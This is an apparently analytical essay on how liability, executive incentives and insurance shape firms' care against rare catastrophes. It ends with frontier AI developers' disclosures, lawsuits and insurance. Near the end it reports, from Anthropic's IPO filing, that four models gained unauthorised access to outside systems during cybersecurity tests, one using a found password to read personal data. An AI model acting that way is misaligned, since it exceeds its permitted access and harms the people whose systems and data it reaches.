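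Whether firms became safer or left the market depended largely on how much they would lose by leaving. PG&E had to keep serving its customers, so it changed how it ran its power lines. The large oil companies built containment equipment so that they could keep drilling in deep water. Vaccine makers with thin margins and suppliers with almost no revenue from implants left, as did many small Texas drillers when they had to post a bond. A firm with a very profitable product is unlikely to leave so readily, but if its first serious accident is also its largest, it will not have faced smaller claims beforehand to make it more careful.

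## Do managers look far enough ahead for a remote liability to matter?

A firm that has never had a serious accident will take precautions against one only if its managers look ahead. They may not look far enough, because they care about a shorter period than shareholders do and expect to leave before anything goes wrong. They may also misjudge very small probabilities, for instance by treating a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero.

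Writers often merge these two explanations, but they call for different remedies. A rule that takes money from a manager if an accident happens after she leaves may sway one who is impatient, but it will have no effect on one who is sure the accident cannot happen.

### What a short tenure changes

The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, argues that managers are hard to hold accountable for very rare accidents because they stay in their jobs for only a few years. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a chief executive who stays for five years has about a 0.5% chance of being in charge when it happens. But if she skips a precaution that costs $20m a year, the savings raise profits every quarter.

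But a short tenure does not by itself make skipping the precaution a good bet, because it reduces both the savings and the risk during her time in the job. Suppose the precaution would halve the risk, and the firm could pay for the full $100bn of harm. Skipping it for five years saves $100m but adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of a $100bn loss, an expected cost of $250m. An executive who bore 1% of the firm's gains and losses would still buy the precaution.

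But few executives could pay 1% of a $100bn loss, which is $1bn, so most are judgment-proof, like small oil drillers. An executive who gets 1% of the savings gains $1m, but if the most she can lose is $50m, the added risk costs her only an expected $125,000.

Tenure matters more when a precaution costs money now and pays off later. Equipment that cost $300m and halved the risk for 20 years would be worth about $530m to patient shareholders, at a 7% discount rate. Only about $205m of that benefit would come in the first five years, so an executive who expected to leave by then and ignored later benefits would not buy it. The incentive to prevent slow-acting harms is weaker still, since a manager who sold asbestos insulation in 1950 could expect to retire before the lawsuits came.

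### Cutting useful spending to meet a target

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20. They asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to fall just short of its earnings target. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Technology executives were the most willing to do both.

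Another question described a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance that their company would take the project at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts. The chance fell to 59% if the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share. In interviews, executives worried more about their careers than about their bonuses.

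Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and because the question put maintenance in the same list as advertising, it is unclear how many would have cut spending on safety. Nor are such cuts always foolish. When eBay missed a forecast by one cent in early 2005, its shares fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Graham and colleagues accept that sacrificing some long-term value may be an executive's best choice when investors react like this. But the stock market can't be the only cause, because executives at private companies were at least as willing to cut discretionary spending. (Only 46 of the companies were private.)

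Workplace injury records give more direct evidence about safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. They used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. Within the first group, injury rates were higher where employees worked harder or the firm had made unusual spending cuts.

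Financial weakness alone does not explain this pattern, because firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just met them. The gap was also smaller in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers therefore seem to give weight to a liability that arrives quickly, even when they have an earnings target to meet, but a tail liability almost never arrives within a manager's tenure.

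A shortage of cash can look like impatience. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Cohn and Wardlaw also used three natural experiments:

- a 2004 tax break that let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply
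- the 2008 credit crisis, which squeezed companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time
- swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses

Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it, although the oil-price test covered only 19 affected firms. Managers who are short of cash may cut safety spending even when they know it is worthwhile, and longer tenures would not prevent that. Pressure from lenders can have the same effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* found that injuries rose when a firm broke the terms of its loans and its creditors gained power over it.

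Some outside scrutiny seems to improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts, especially where the firm's own governance was weak. So analysts may lead managers to cut corners to meet a forecast, but they may also notice when safety gets worse.

### Treating a small probability as zero

Even people who would bear a loss themselves often ignore it if it is unlikely enough. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments in which many participants bid nothing for insurance or warranties against unlikely losses. Short tenure cannot explain their choice, because they had no successor to leave the risk to. The same work reports that before Bhopal, chemical companies thought such an accident too unlikely to deserve attention.

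Trout explains that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to give them far too much weight. They also find such probabilities hard to compare. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant, and found that they needed a good deal of context, such as comparisons with more familiar risks, to judge how safe one plant was relative to another.

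Most of this research concerns ordinary people rather than companies, which can hire experts to do the calculation. But a calculation does not help if managers never ask for one. Kunreuther and Useem (2018), in *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, drew on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 large US companies. They describe decision-makers who put some disasters below a "threshold level of concern" and then stop thinking about them. (They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example, though they interviewed nobody there.)

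Kunreuther and Useem suggest describing the risk over a longer period. A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a better than 1 in 4 chance of happening within 30 years, which sounds much more worrying. Extending the period works less well for rarer disasters.

| Yearly chance | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
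| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A manager who ignores any risk with less than a 5% chance of happening would start to worry about the 1 in 100 disaster but would still ignore the others. To take those into account, someone has to multiply the chance of each disaster by the size of the loss.

### Attention after a disaster

A disaster can persuade managers to take remote risks seriously when a calculation often cannot. In *Wharton's Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem discuss their new book* (Knowledge at Wharton), Kunreuther recalls that firms paid very little attention to unlikely disasters before the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Executives named those attacks, major hurricanes, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Japanese earthquake as the events that had changed their minds, though many had not suffered directly from all four.

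These interviews are weak evidence about firms that have never had a crisis. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018), all the leaders who described better preparation had already been through a crisis, and some who had not were doing less. The insurer Travelers paid for the research, and insurers have an interest in making companies think about disasters.

Attention to a risk tends to fade if no new disaster follows. The economist Justin Gallagher found that more Americans buy flood insurance in the year after a flood, but the number then falls steadily back to its old level. The danger of another flood usually stays the same throughout. Companies may forget more slowly than households because they have written procedures, or faster because employees who remember the disaster leave.

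Routines can keep attention from fading. After a bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, Rick Rescorla, the head of security at the bank Morgan Stanley, made its staff practise evacuating their tower every year. On September 11, 2001, he got nearly all of them out, including employees who had joined after the bombing. But the drills began only after an attack on the same building, and most firms facing a remote liability will not have had a similar warning.

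### Bankers who could lose their own wealth

If managers neglect a danger because other people would pay for it, making the managers pay should make them more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tested this by studying bank presidents in New England between 1867 and 1880. The presidents typically owned a large share of their banks and had double liability, so a failure could cost them twice what they had invested.

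How much a president could lose also depended on when he had married. Under the old law, a wife's property became her husband's, so the bank's creditors could reach it. In the 1840s, New England states began to let women keep their own property, but only if they married after the law changed. A president who married after the change could therefore protect part of the household's wealth.

Banks whose presidents had this protection borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were slower to admit that loans had gone bad. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for presidents with rich wives, who had the most to protect. Koudijs and colleagues controlled for each president's state, age and age at first marriage, so age differences between presidents do not easily explain the result.

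Greater liability might have made bankers too cautious to finance useful projects. To check, Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers had adopted steam power, which required a large investment up front. Firms near more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the local bankers' extra protection made no difference. Even so, Koudijs says in *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar 2018) that it is hard to know how much personal liability is right.

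This study is the best evidence that personal exposure changes what managers do, but bank failure was not a remote risk. Bankers had seen other banks fail, and a severe depression began during the study period. A bank president could also lose a large part of his wealth, and his stake was large compared with a small bank's losses, whereas a modern executive's fortune is tiny compared with the harm from a major industrial disaster. The study therefore supports the claim that managers respond to losses they expect to bear, but it doesn't show that they would respond to a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss.

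### Suing directors

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to monitor a company's risks, but directors seldom pay damages. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, which lets companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness. Directors can still owe damages if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to monitor a risk central to the business.

Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss safety regularly. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5m. Their insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

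A suit like this gives directors little financial reason to fear an accident, but it does encourage them to put safety on the agenda, which may help with dangers the board would otherwise ignore. It helps less once the board has a committee and regular reports, because Delaware courts rarely punish directors for weighing a known risk badly. In Japan, the suit against TEPCO's executives briefly produced damages that none of them could have paid, and an amount that large is no more useful as a price for risk.

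### Paying executives for safety

A safety bonus doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit, but it has to depend on something the company can measure every year. Transocean, whose rig exploded at Macondo, based part of its executives' 2010 bonuses on injury rates and the potential severity of incidents. The explosion killed eleven men, nine of whom worked for Transocean. The company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its safest year ever by these measures, and it paid executives about two-thirds of the target safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

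The formula worked as written, because one explosion adds only a few injuries to the yearly count at a company with thousands of workers. BP had also rewarded low injury rates before the explosion at its Texas City refinery. A bonus based on things that make a disaster more likely, such as overdue maintenance or ignored alarms, would be better, even though managers can manipulate those measures too.

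Another approach is to pay executives later. Kunreuther and Useem recommend incentives that last several years, such as stock options. Options seem poorly suited to rare but ruinous liability, because they gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. Koudijs and colleagues note that bankers whose pay depends heavily on the share price usually take more risk.

Holding back cash and cancelling it after an accident avoids that problem, but the incentive is still weak. Suppose a company withholds $5m from an executive for 15 years, and she can buy equipment that halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of an accident for the whole period. The equipment raises the expected value of her $5m by only about $37,000. If buying it costs her more than that in lost bonuses, she is better off not buying it.

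### Do owners take a longer view?

Share prices are the best reason to doubt that managers' short tenures matter much. If investors expect a company's neglect to cost them money in ten years, they will pay less for its shares today, and an executive who owns shares will lose money before she leaves. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's value was about 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. Bad management could cause both the injuries and the lower value, but the finding is consistent with investors caring about safety.

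Investors can do this only for dangers they can see. In the earlier example, skipping the precaution saves $20m a year and adds $50m a year in expected damages, a net loss of $30m a year. At a 7% discount rate, that should lower the company's value by about $430m, or 0.2% of the value of a $200bn company. Share prices often move more than that in a day. Investors who see the higher profits but not the missing precaution will raise the price.

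Even patient shareholders may want the company to neglect a danger. DuPont's decision to keep polluting may have been a rational bet for its owners. If so, longer tenures for its managers would not have changed it. A manager's short horizon adds to the problem mainly when the company can pay for the harm, victims are likely to collect compensation, and precautions would save the company more than they cost over time.

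A founder who keeps a large stake for decades has a much stronger reason to buy such precautions than a chief executive who will leave in five years. But limited liability caps the founder's loss at the value of the shares. Even over 30 years, the founder has only a 3% chance of seeing an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which is small enough for many people to treat as zero.

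## Does insurance turn a remote loss into a cost that firms feel now?

A founder may ignore an accident that has a 3% chance of happening in 30 years, but a yearly bill is harder to ignore. An insurer that takes on a firm's liability has to estimate what the firm's accidents will cost on average and charge at least that much. If the premium depends on how the firm behaves, becoming safer saves the firm money immediately.

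Suppose a company with $10m of assets stores a chemical that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200m of harm. Without insurance the company can lose only $10m, so its expected payment is $10,000 a year. Sprinklers that halve the risk are worth $100,000 a year to society but only $5,000 to the company. If the company must carry $200m of insurance, the premium will be at least $200,000 a year, and a fair discount for installing the sprinklers would be $100,000.

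Because the discount raises this year's profits, it can sway a manager who expects to leave soon or who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that insurance can also produce the right level of care where fines after an accident do not, because small firms avoid the fines by going bankrupt. But insurance does not solve the problem that victims may struggle to prove their claims. If they win only half the time, the insurer expects to pay half as much, and the premium and the discount shrink accordingly.

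### Moral hazard and how insurers fight it

Insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for the accident. If the company in the example pays a flat $200,000 for insurance with or without sprinklers, installing them saves it nothing. This problem is called moral hazard, and it leads insurers to cover less than the whole loss, as Parra and Winter (2023) explain in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*.

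Insurers have other tools, which Baker and Swedloff sort into seven kinds in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*. The table gives examples of the main ones, several taken from Trout.

| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | Insurers charged Texas drillers more for their bonds if they had poor safety records |
| Deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer pays) | Owners of fuel tanks pay the first $5,000 or $10,000 of a claim |
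| Inspections | Nuclear engineers who work for an insurer inspect US reactors, and their ratings affect the premium |
| Conditions | Cyber insurers require customers to protect logins with a second proof of identity |
| Refusal | An insurer dropped West Fertilizer over safety |
| Research and lobbying | US car insurers developed crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags |

These tools have limits. A $10,000 deductible is tiny compared with a $200m loss. An insurer's refusal to cover a firm works only if the firm cannot operate uninsured or buy cover elsewhere, and West Fertilizer found another insurer.

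### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that premiums can make firms safer comes from petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode underground and leak fuel into groundwater, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station is worth. In 1988 the EPA issued rules requiring tank owners to show they could pay at least $1m per leak, by buying insurance or joining a state fund.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, which drew most of their money from fuel taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, however old or leaky the tank was. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

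*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change. Private premiums depended heavily on the tank. One large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. Another refused to cover a typical system from 1975.

These prices were high enough to affect an owner's decision. For a station with three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old, replacing them a year sooner saved about $3,300 in premiums, while doing the $100,000 project a year early cost the owner about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would have had the same cost and saved nothing.

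| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.5 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.2 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.6 | 1.8 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But the leak rate fell by 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois. Over eight years that difference amounts to about 3,200 leaks, which would have cost about $400m to clean up at $125,000 each.

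Sites closed at about the same rate in each state, so closing more of them does not explain Michigan's greater improvement. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. At these sites, the average number of tanks over 20 years old stayed level in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois. Most of the rest of the extra improvement came from sites that eventually closed, which in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

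Yin and colleagues think private insurance is unlikely to have led owners to hide leaks, even though a claim raises the premium. Inspectors check the ground when an owner removes a tank, the penalty for not reporting a leak is $11,000 a day, and an insurer can cancel the cover of an owner who conceals a leak.

Another reason the headline estimate is probably too high is that Michigan started with more leaks, so an equal percentage fall would have removed more of them there. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5, and the extra improvement would be about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Only one state changed its system, so anything else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could also have contributed. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues hoped other researchers would repeat the test in those states.

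Even if the estimate is right, it concerns a common accident. About one Michigan site in 15 leaked each year in the early 1990s, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from. Evidence on other kinds of pollution is mixed. Trout cites two studies of environmental insurance in China. One found signs of moral hazard, and the other found at best a weak improvement.

### Safer than what?

Tank owners were insured both before and after Michigan's change. The study therefore shows that insurance priced by risk is better than insurance at a flat fee, but not that insured firms are safer than uninsured ones.

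The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 critique Trout discusses, think supporters of insurance often miss this distinction. In their view, most of what insurers do merely limits the carelessness that insurance encourages. A deductible, for instance, just leaves part of the firm's loss uninsured. They also point out that an insurer may gain little by teaching a customer to be safer, because a rival can then offer that customer a lower price.

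Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replies that the answer depends on how careful the firm would have been without insurance. An insurer's supervision adds little if the firm already faces the full cost of its accidents, but a judgment-proof firm may be taking almost no care, so even mediocre supervision could help. That seems right, and it fits the Texas drillers, many of whom had little to lose before the state made them post bonds.

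### Directors' insurers barely look

Almost all US public companies, including Boeing, buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. An insurer that pays for directors' mistakes seems to have a strong reason to check how they run the company.

Baker and Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006). They found that directors' and officers' liability insurers neither monitor a company's governance nor manage the cost of defending it in court. Insurance Journal reported that, unlike property insurers, these insurers did not require or provide services to prevent losses, and that they let customers choose their own lawyers. According to *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on Baker and Griffith's later book, premiums did not vary with risk.

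Baker and Griffith put this down partly to managers buying the insurance for self-serving reasons. A manager who wants protection presumably won't look for an insurer that interferes. In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) gives another explanation, that insurers can recoup their losses from the same customer in later years. If an insurer pays a $20m claim and then charges the company an extra $5m a year for four years, it has in effect made a loan. The company still bears the loss, but the insurer had little reason to prevent it, and the directors responsible may have left by the time the company has paid. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers from time to time.

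### Cyber insurers made money without making firms safer

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market for insurance against hacking. It expected insurers to work out which defences were effective and reward firms that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

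Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires to assess firms' security. A firm can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, and checking properly would take time and expertise. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its defences often paid the same as before.

Insurers also failed to learn much from their own claims. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the lawyers whom insurers provide after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victims of the breach use the record in court. DuPont's executives had a similar reason to put off studying C8.

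Trout is more positive about cyber insurers' pricing. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3bn of insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32% of the premiums cyber insurers collected. Trout attributes a later surge in claims to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date its start to 2019, before the pandemic. In any case, profits are poor evidence of safety, as Trout partly concedes. An insurer that charges 100 similar firms $12,000 each and pays out $1m in claims has $200,000 left, even if it can't tell which firms are careless.

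Insurers may even benefit as a group when a danger persists. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, points out that when insurers pay ransoms, the money funds more hacking, which increases demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately raise risks, and car insurers' campaign for airbags is a good counterexample.

### What firms did when the price jumped

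The price of US liability insurance rose abruptly in 1985 and 1986, by more than the increase in expected claims could explain. *Corporate risk management* (Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen, 2005) cites a survey of 232 large companies. Fewer than 39% of them had coverage limits below $50m before 1986, but more than 65% did in 1986. Nearly half paid over $500,000 that year for cover beyond the standard policy, compared with fewer than 10% in earlier years.

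Beatty and colleagues studied which manufacturers stopped buying product liability insurance. Large firms and firms without debt were more likely to stop, presumably because they could absorb a loss. But firms with very high debt were also more likely to stop. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because shareholders in such firms have little left to protect. Firms whose managers held many stock options, which reward risk-taking, were also more likely to stop, especially if the options were worthless at the current share price.

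Five years later, the firms that had stopped buying insurance had generally reduced their overall risk more than the others and were better able to absorb losses. Like the firms that Gormley and Matsa studied, they seem to have protected themselves financially. Beatty and colleagues had no data on whether these firms also made safer products. In theory, going without insurance should lead to safer products, because a firm that pays for its own accidents gains more from preventing them.

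### Why insurers avoid the largest risks

Insurers can sell cover cheaply when their customers' accidents are unrelated. Suppose 100 customers each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of a $10m loss. The insurer expects to pay $10m a year, and if the losses are independent, $50m will cover the claims in all but about one year in 1,900. If a single event would hit every customer at once, the insurer still expects to pay $10m a year, but it needs $1bn to pay the claims when that event happens.

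If investors want an extra 7% a year for putting that capital at risk, the insurer must charge each customer about $135,000 in the first case and $800,000 in the second, even though each customer's expected loss is $100,000 in both. Cyber insurers face the second case because so many firms rely on the same few operating systems and cloud companies. Many now exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure.

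Insurers also dislike risks without a claims history. Trout explains that they can sell small policies for a new but modest risk while they wait for data. But a single claim for a catastrophic risk could ruin them before they have learned anything, so they tend to leave the market or exclude the risk. For example, terrorism cover became scarce after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government had to step in. By April 2026, US state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

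Insurers handle a danger better when they have thought about it beforehand, even if they cannot measure it well. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not expected such a long shutdown and lost heavily. Slow-acting harms like asbestos disease remain difficult because the claims arrive decades later, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behaviour. An underwriter may also charge too little today and leave the losses to a successor.

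Premiums therefore give firms little reason to prevent the largest accidents. The firm from earlier examples has $10bn of assets and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $100bn of harm, and it could halve that chance by spending $20m a year. It would need about $30bn of insurance before lower premiums and the reduced risk to its own assets justified the spending. By comparison, private insurers sell $500m of liability cover for a US nuclear site.

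### Voluntary and compulsory cover

The firms that most need supervision have the least reason to buy insurance. The company with $10m of assets would not willingly pay $200,000 a year to cover a liability that costs it only $10,000. If insurance is voluntary, most buyers will be firms that could have paid for much of the damage anyway.

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes firms pay to prevent and repair certain kinds of environmental damage, but it lets each member state decide whether to require insurance or other security. Some states, including Spain and Portugal, have required it for certain activities, while most have only encouraged it. Comparing accident rates between the two groups would not show which approach is safer, because the countries also differ in their industries and inspectors.

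The American evidence favours compulsory cover. Michigan's tank owners and Texas's drillers had to buy it, whereas the disappointing markets for directors' and cyber insurance are largely voluntary. But compulsion was not enough, because tank owners in Illinois also had to have cover, and their flat fee gave them no reason to replace an old tank. Michigan's insurers could judge much of the risk from a tank's age and construction, which are far easier to check than a company's computer security.

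Trout finds that nearly all the clearest successes involve customer-owned mutuals such as NEIL. Specialised insurers also do well. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for reactors, so it need not worry that a rival will benefit from its safety work. Under a negligence rule, though, a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because courts often judge a firm against what its competitors do. Strict liability removes that incentive and makes hiring better lawyers a less effective substitute for preventing accidents.

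An insurer with this kind of power can influence a firm even when its policy covers a tiny part of the possible harm. If the annual risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000, halving it would cut the fair premium for a $500m policy by only about $250,000 a year, too little to persuade an owner to spend $20m on the reduction. But a reactor cannot legally run without insurance, so the owner may have to spend the money if the only available insurer insists.

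## What have frontier AI developers done about their own exposure so far?

Unlike reactor owners, frontier AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much liability insurance to buy. The fullest public account of one developer's position is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on October 26, 2026. A US company must file this form, which describes the risks it faces, before it first sells shares to the public.

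### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it safely. The company conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read someone's personal information (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

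Anthropic also warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

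Anthropic therefore knows about its tail liability, but it may not have factored the cost into its decisions. US securities law gives any company a strong reason to list its risks. If a company leaves out an important one and its shares later fall, people who bought them can sue, and the company may owe damages even if the omission was an honest mistake. These claims arrive within a few years, and a missing warning is easy to prove. The 93 pages do show a developer responding to liability, but the liability is to shareholders. A warning costs almost nothing, and Anthropic can publish one without training or testing any model differently.

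Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly argues that Anthropic wrote at length about risks to investors and little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. Word count is a poor guide to how worried a company is. Mills gives a figure of 15,600 words for Meta, but Meta sold its first shares in 2012, long before it trained large language models. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, wrote 50,400 words.

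In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In the filing's main passage on existential risk, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns, but gives no estimate of its own. Nolan reports, however, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

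Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations or monitoring show that more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. It gave test results, rather than expected legal damages, as the reason for this caution. It also warned that its models may improve faster than its safety measures.

### What other developers have disclosed

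SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Its best-known AI warnings to investors concern more ordinary harms. It said the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. It also warned that inquiries into sexualised images could lead to lawsuits and the loss of access to some markets, which had already happened, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported.

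SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) includes a list of 14 main areas of risk written by Marex, the firm that ran the UK share offer. It covers AI under regulation, along with data, privacy and content, but does not mention catastrophic harm. However, the list is only a summary, and SpaceX's own section on risks runs to 38 pages.

By the end of 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530m for possible litigation losses, some of it perhaps for complaints about Grok's images. The reserve is not evidence of how the company views the risk of a catastrophe, because under US accounting rules companies set money aside only for losses that are probable and that they can estimate. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of owing $100bn has an expected cost of $100m a year, but it would add nothing to the reserve, so managers who watch the reported accounts would not see it there.

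SpaceX's purchase of xAI also runs against the usual pattern of separating risky businesses from valuable assets, because it put a risky AI business into a group that investors valued at more than $1tn. But xAI is a subsidiary, so limited liability may still protect the rest of the group from its debts. Satter and colleagues could not establish whether a regulator's ban would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI.

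Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been public companies for years, and both mention legal liability from AI in their annual reports, in general terms and among many other risks. OpenAI had lawyers working on a sale of its shares in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*.

### Lawsuits that have already arrived

Developers have reacted more visibly to lawsuits over harms that have already happened. In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the maximum for the roughly 480,000 books eventually covered would have been about $72bn, far more than Anthropic then had.

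Anthropic settled for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay the whole sum. The payment would have seriously hurt most companies, but it was about 1% of the $131bn that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand by the time it filed for its IPO.

The case also contains some evidence that a developer took a liability into account in advance. According to the judge's ruling, Anthropic became less keen on training with pirated books for legal reasons. In 2024, months before the authors sued, it began a project to buy and scan millions of printed books. But it kept the pirated copies and had to pay for them. This liability was unusually easy to foresee. Copyright owners could prove what they owned, a statute set the range of damages, and a second-hand book costs a few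 dollars.

OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. The company was facing bad publicity and questions from regulators too, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. Like PG&E after its fires, OpenAI was responding to a harm that had already happened and led to a legal claim.

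### Insurance and the developers' own money

General insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Regulators later approved most requests of this kind.

Many of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, but they can increase developers' exposure too. A bank whose insurer will not cover an AI system's mistakes has more reason to ask the system's maker for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if someone else sues the bank. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. The developers took on this liability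 voluntarily because it helped them sell their products.

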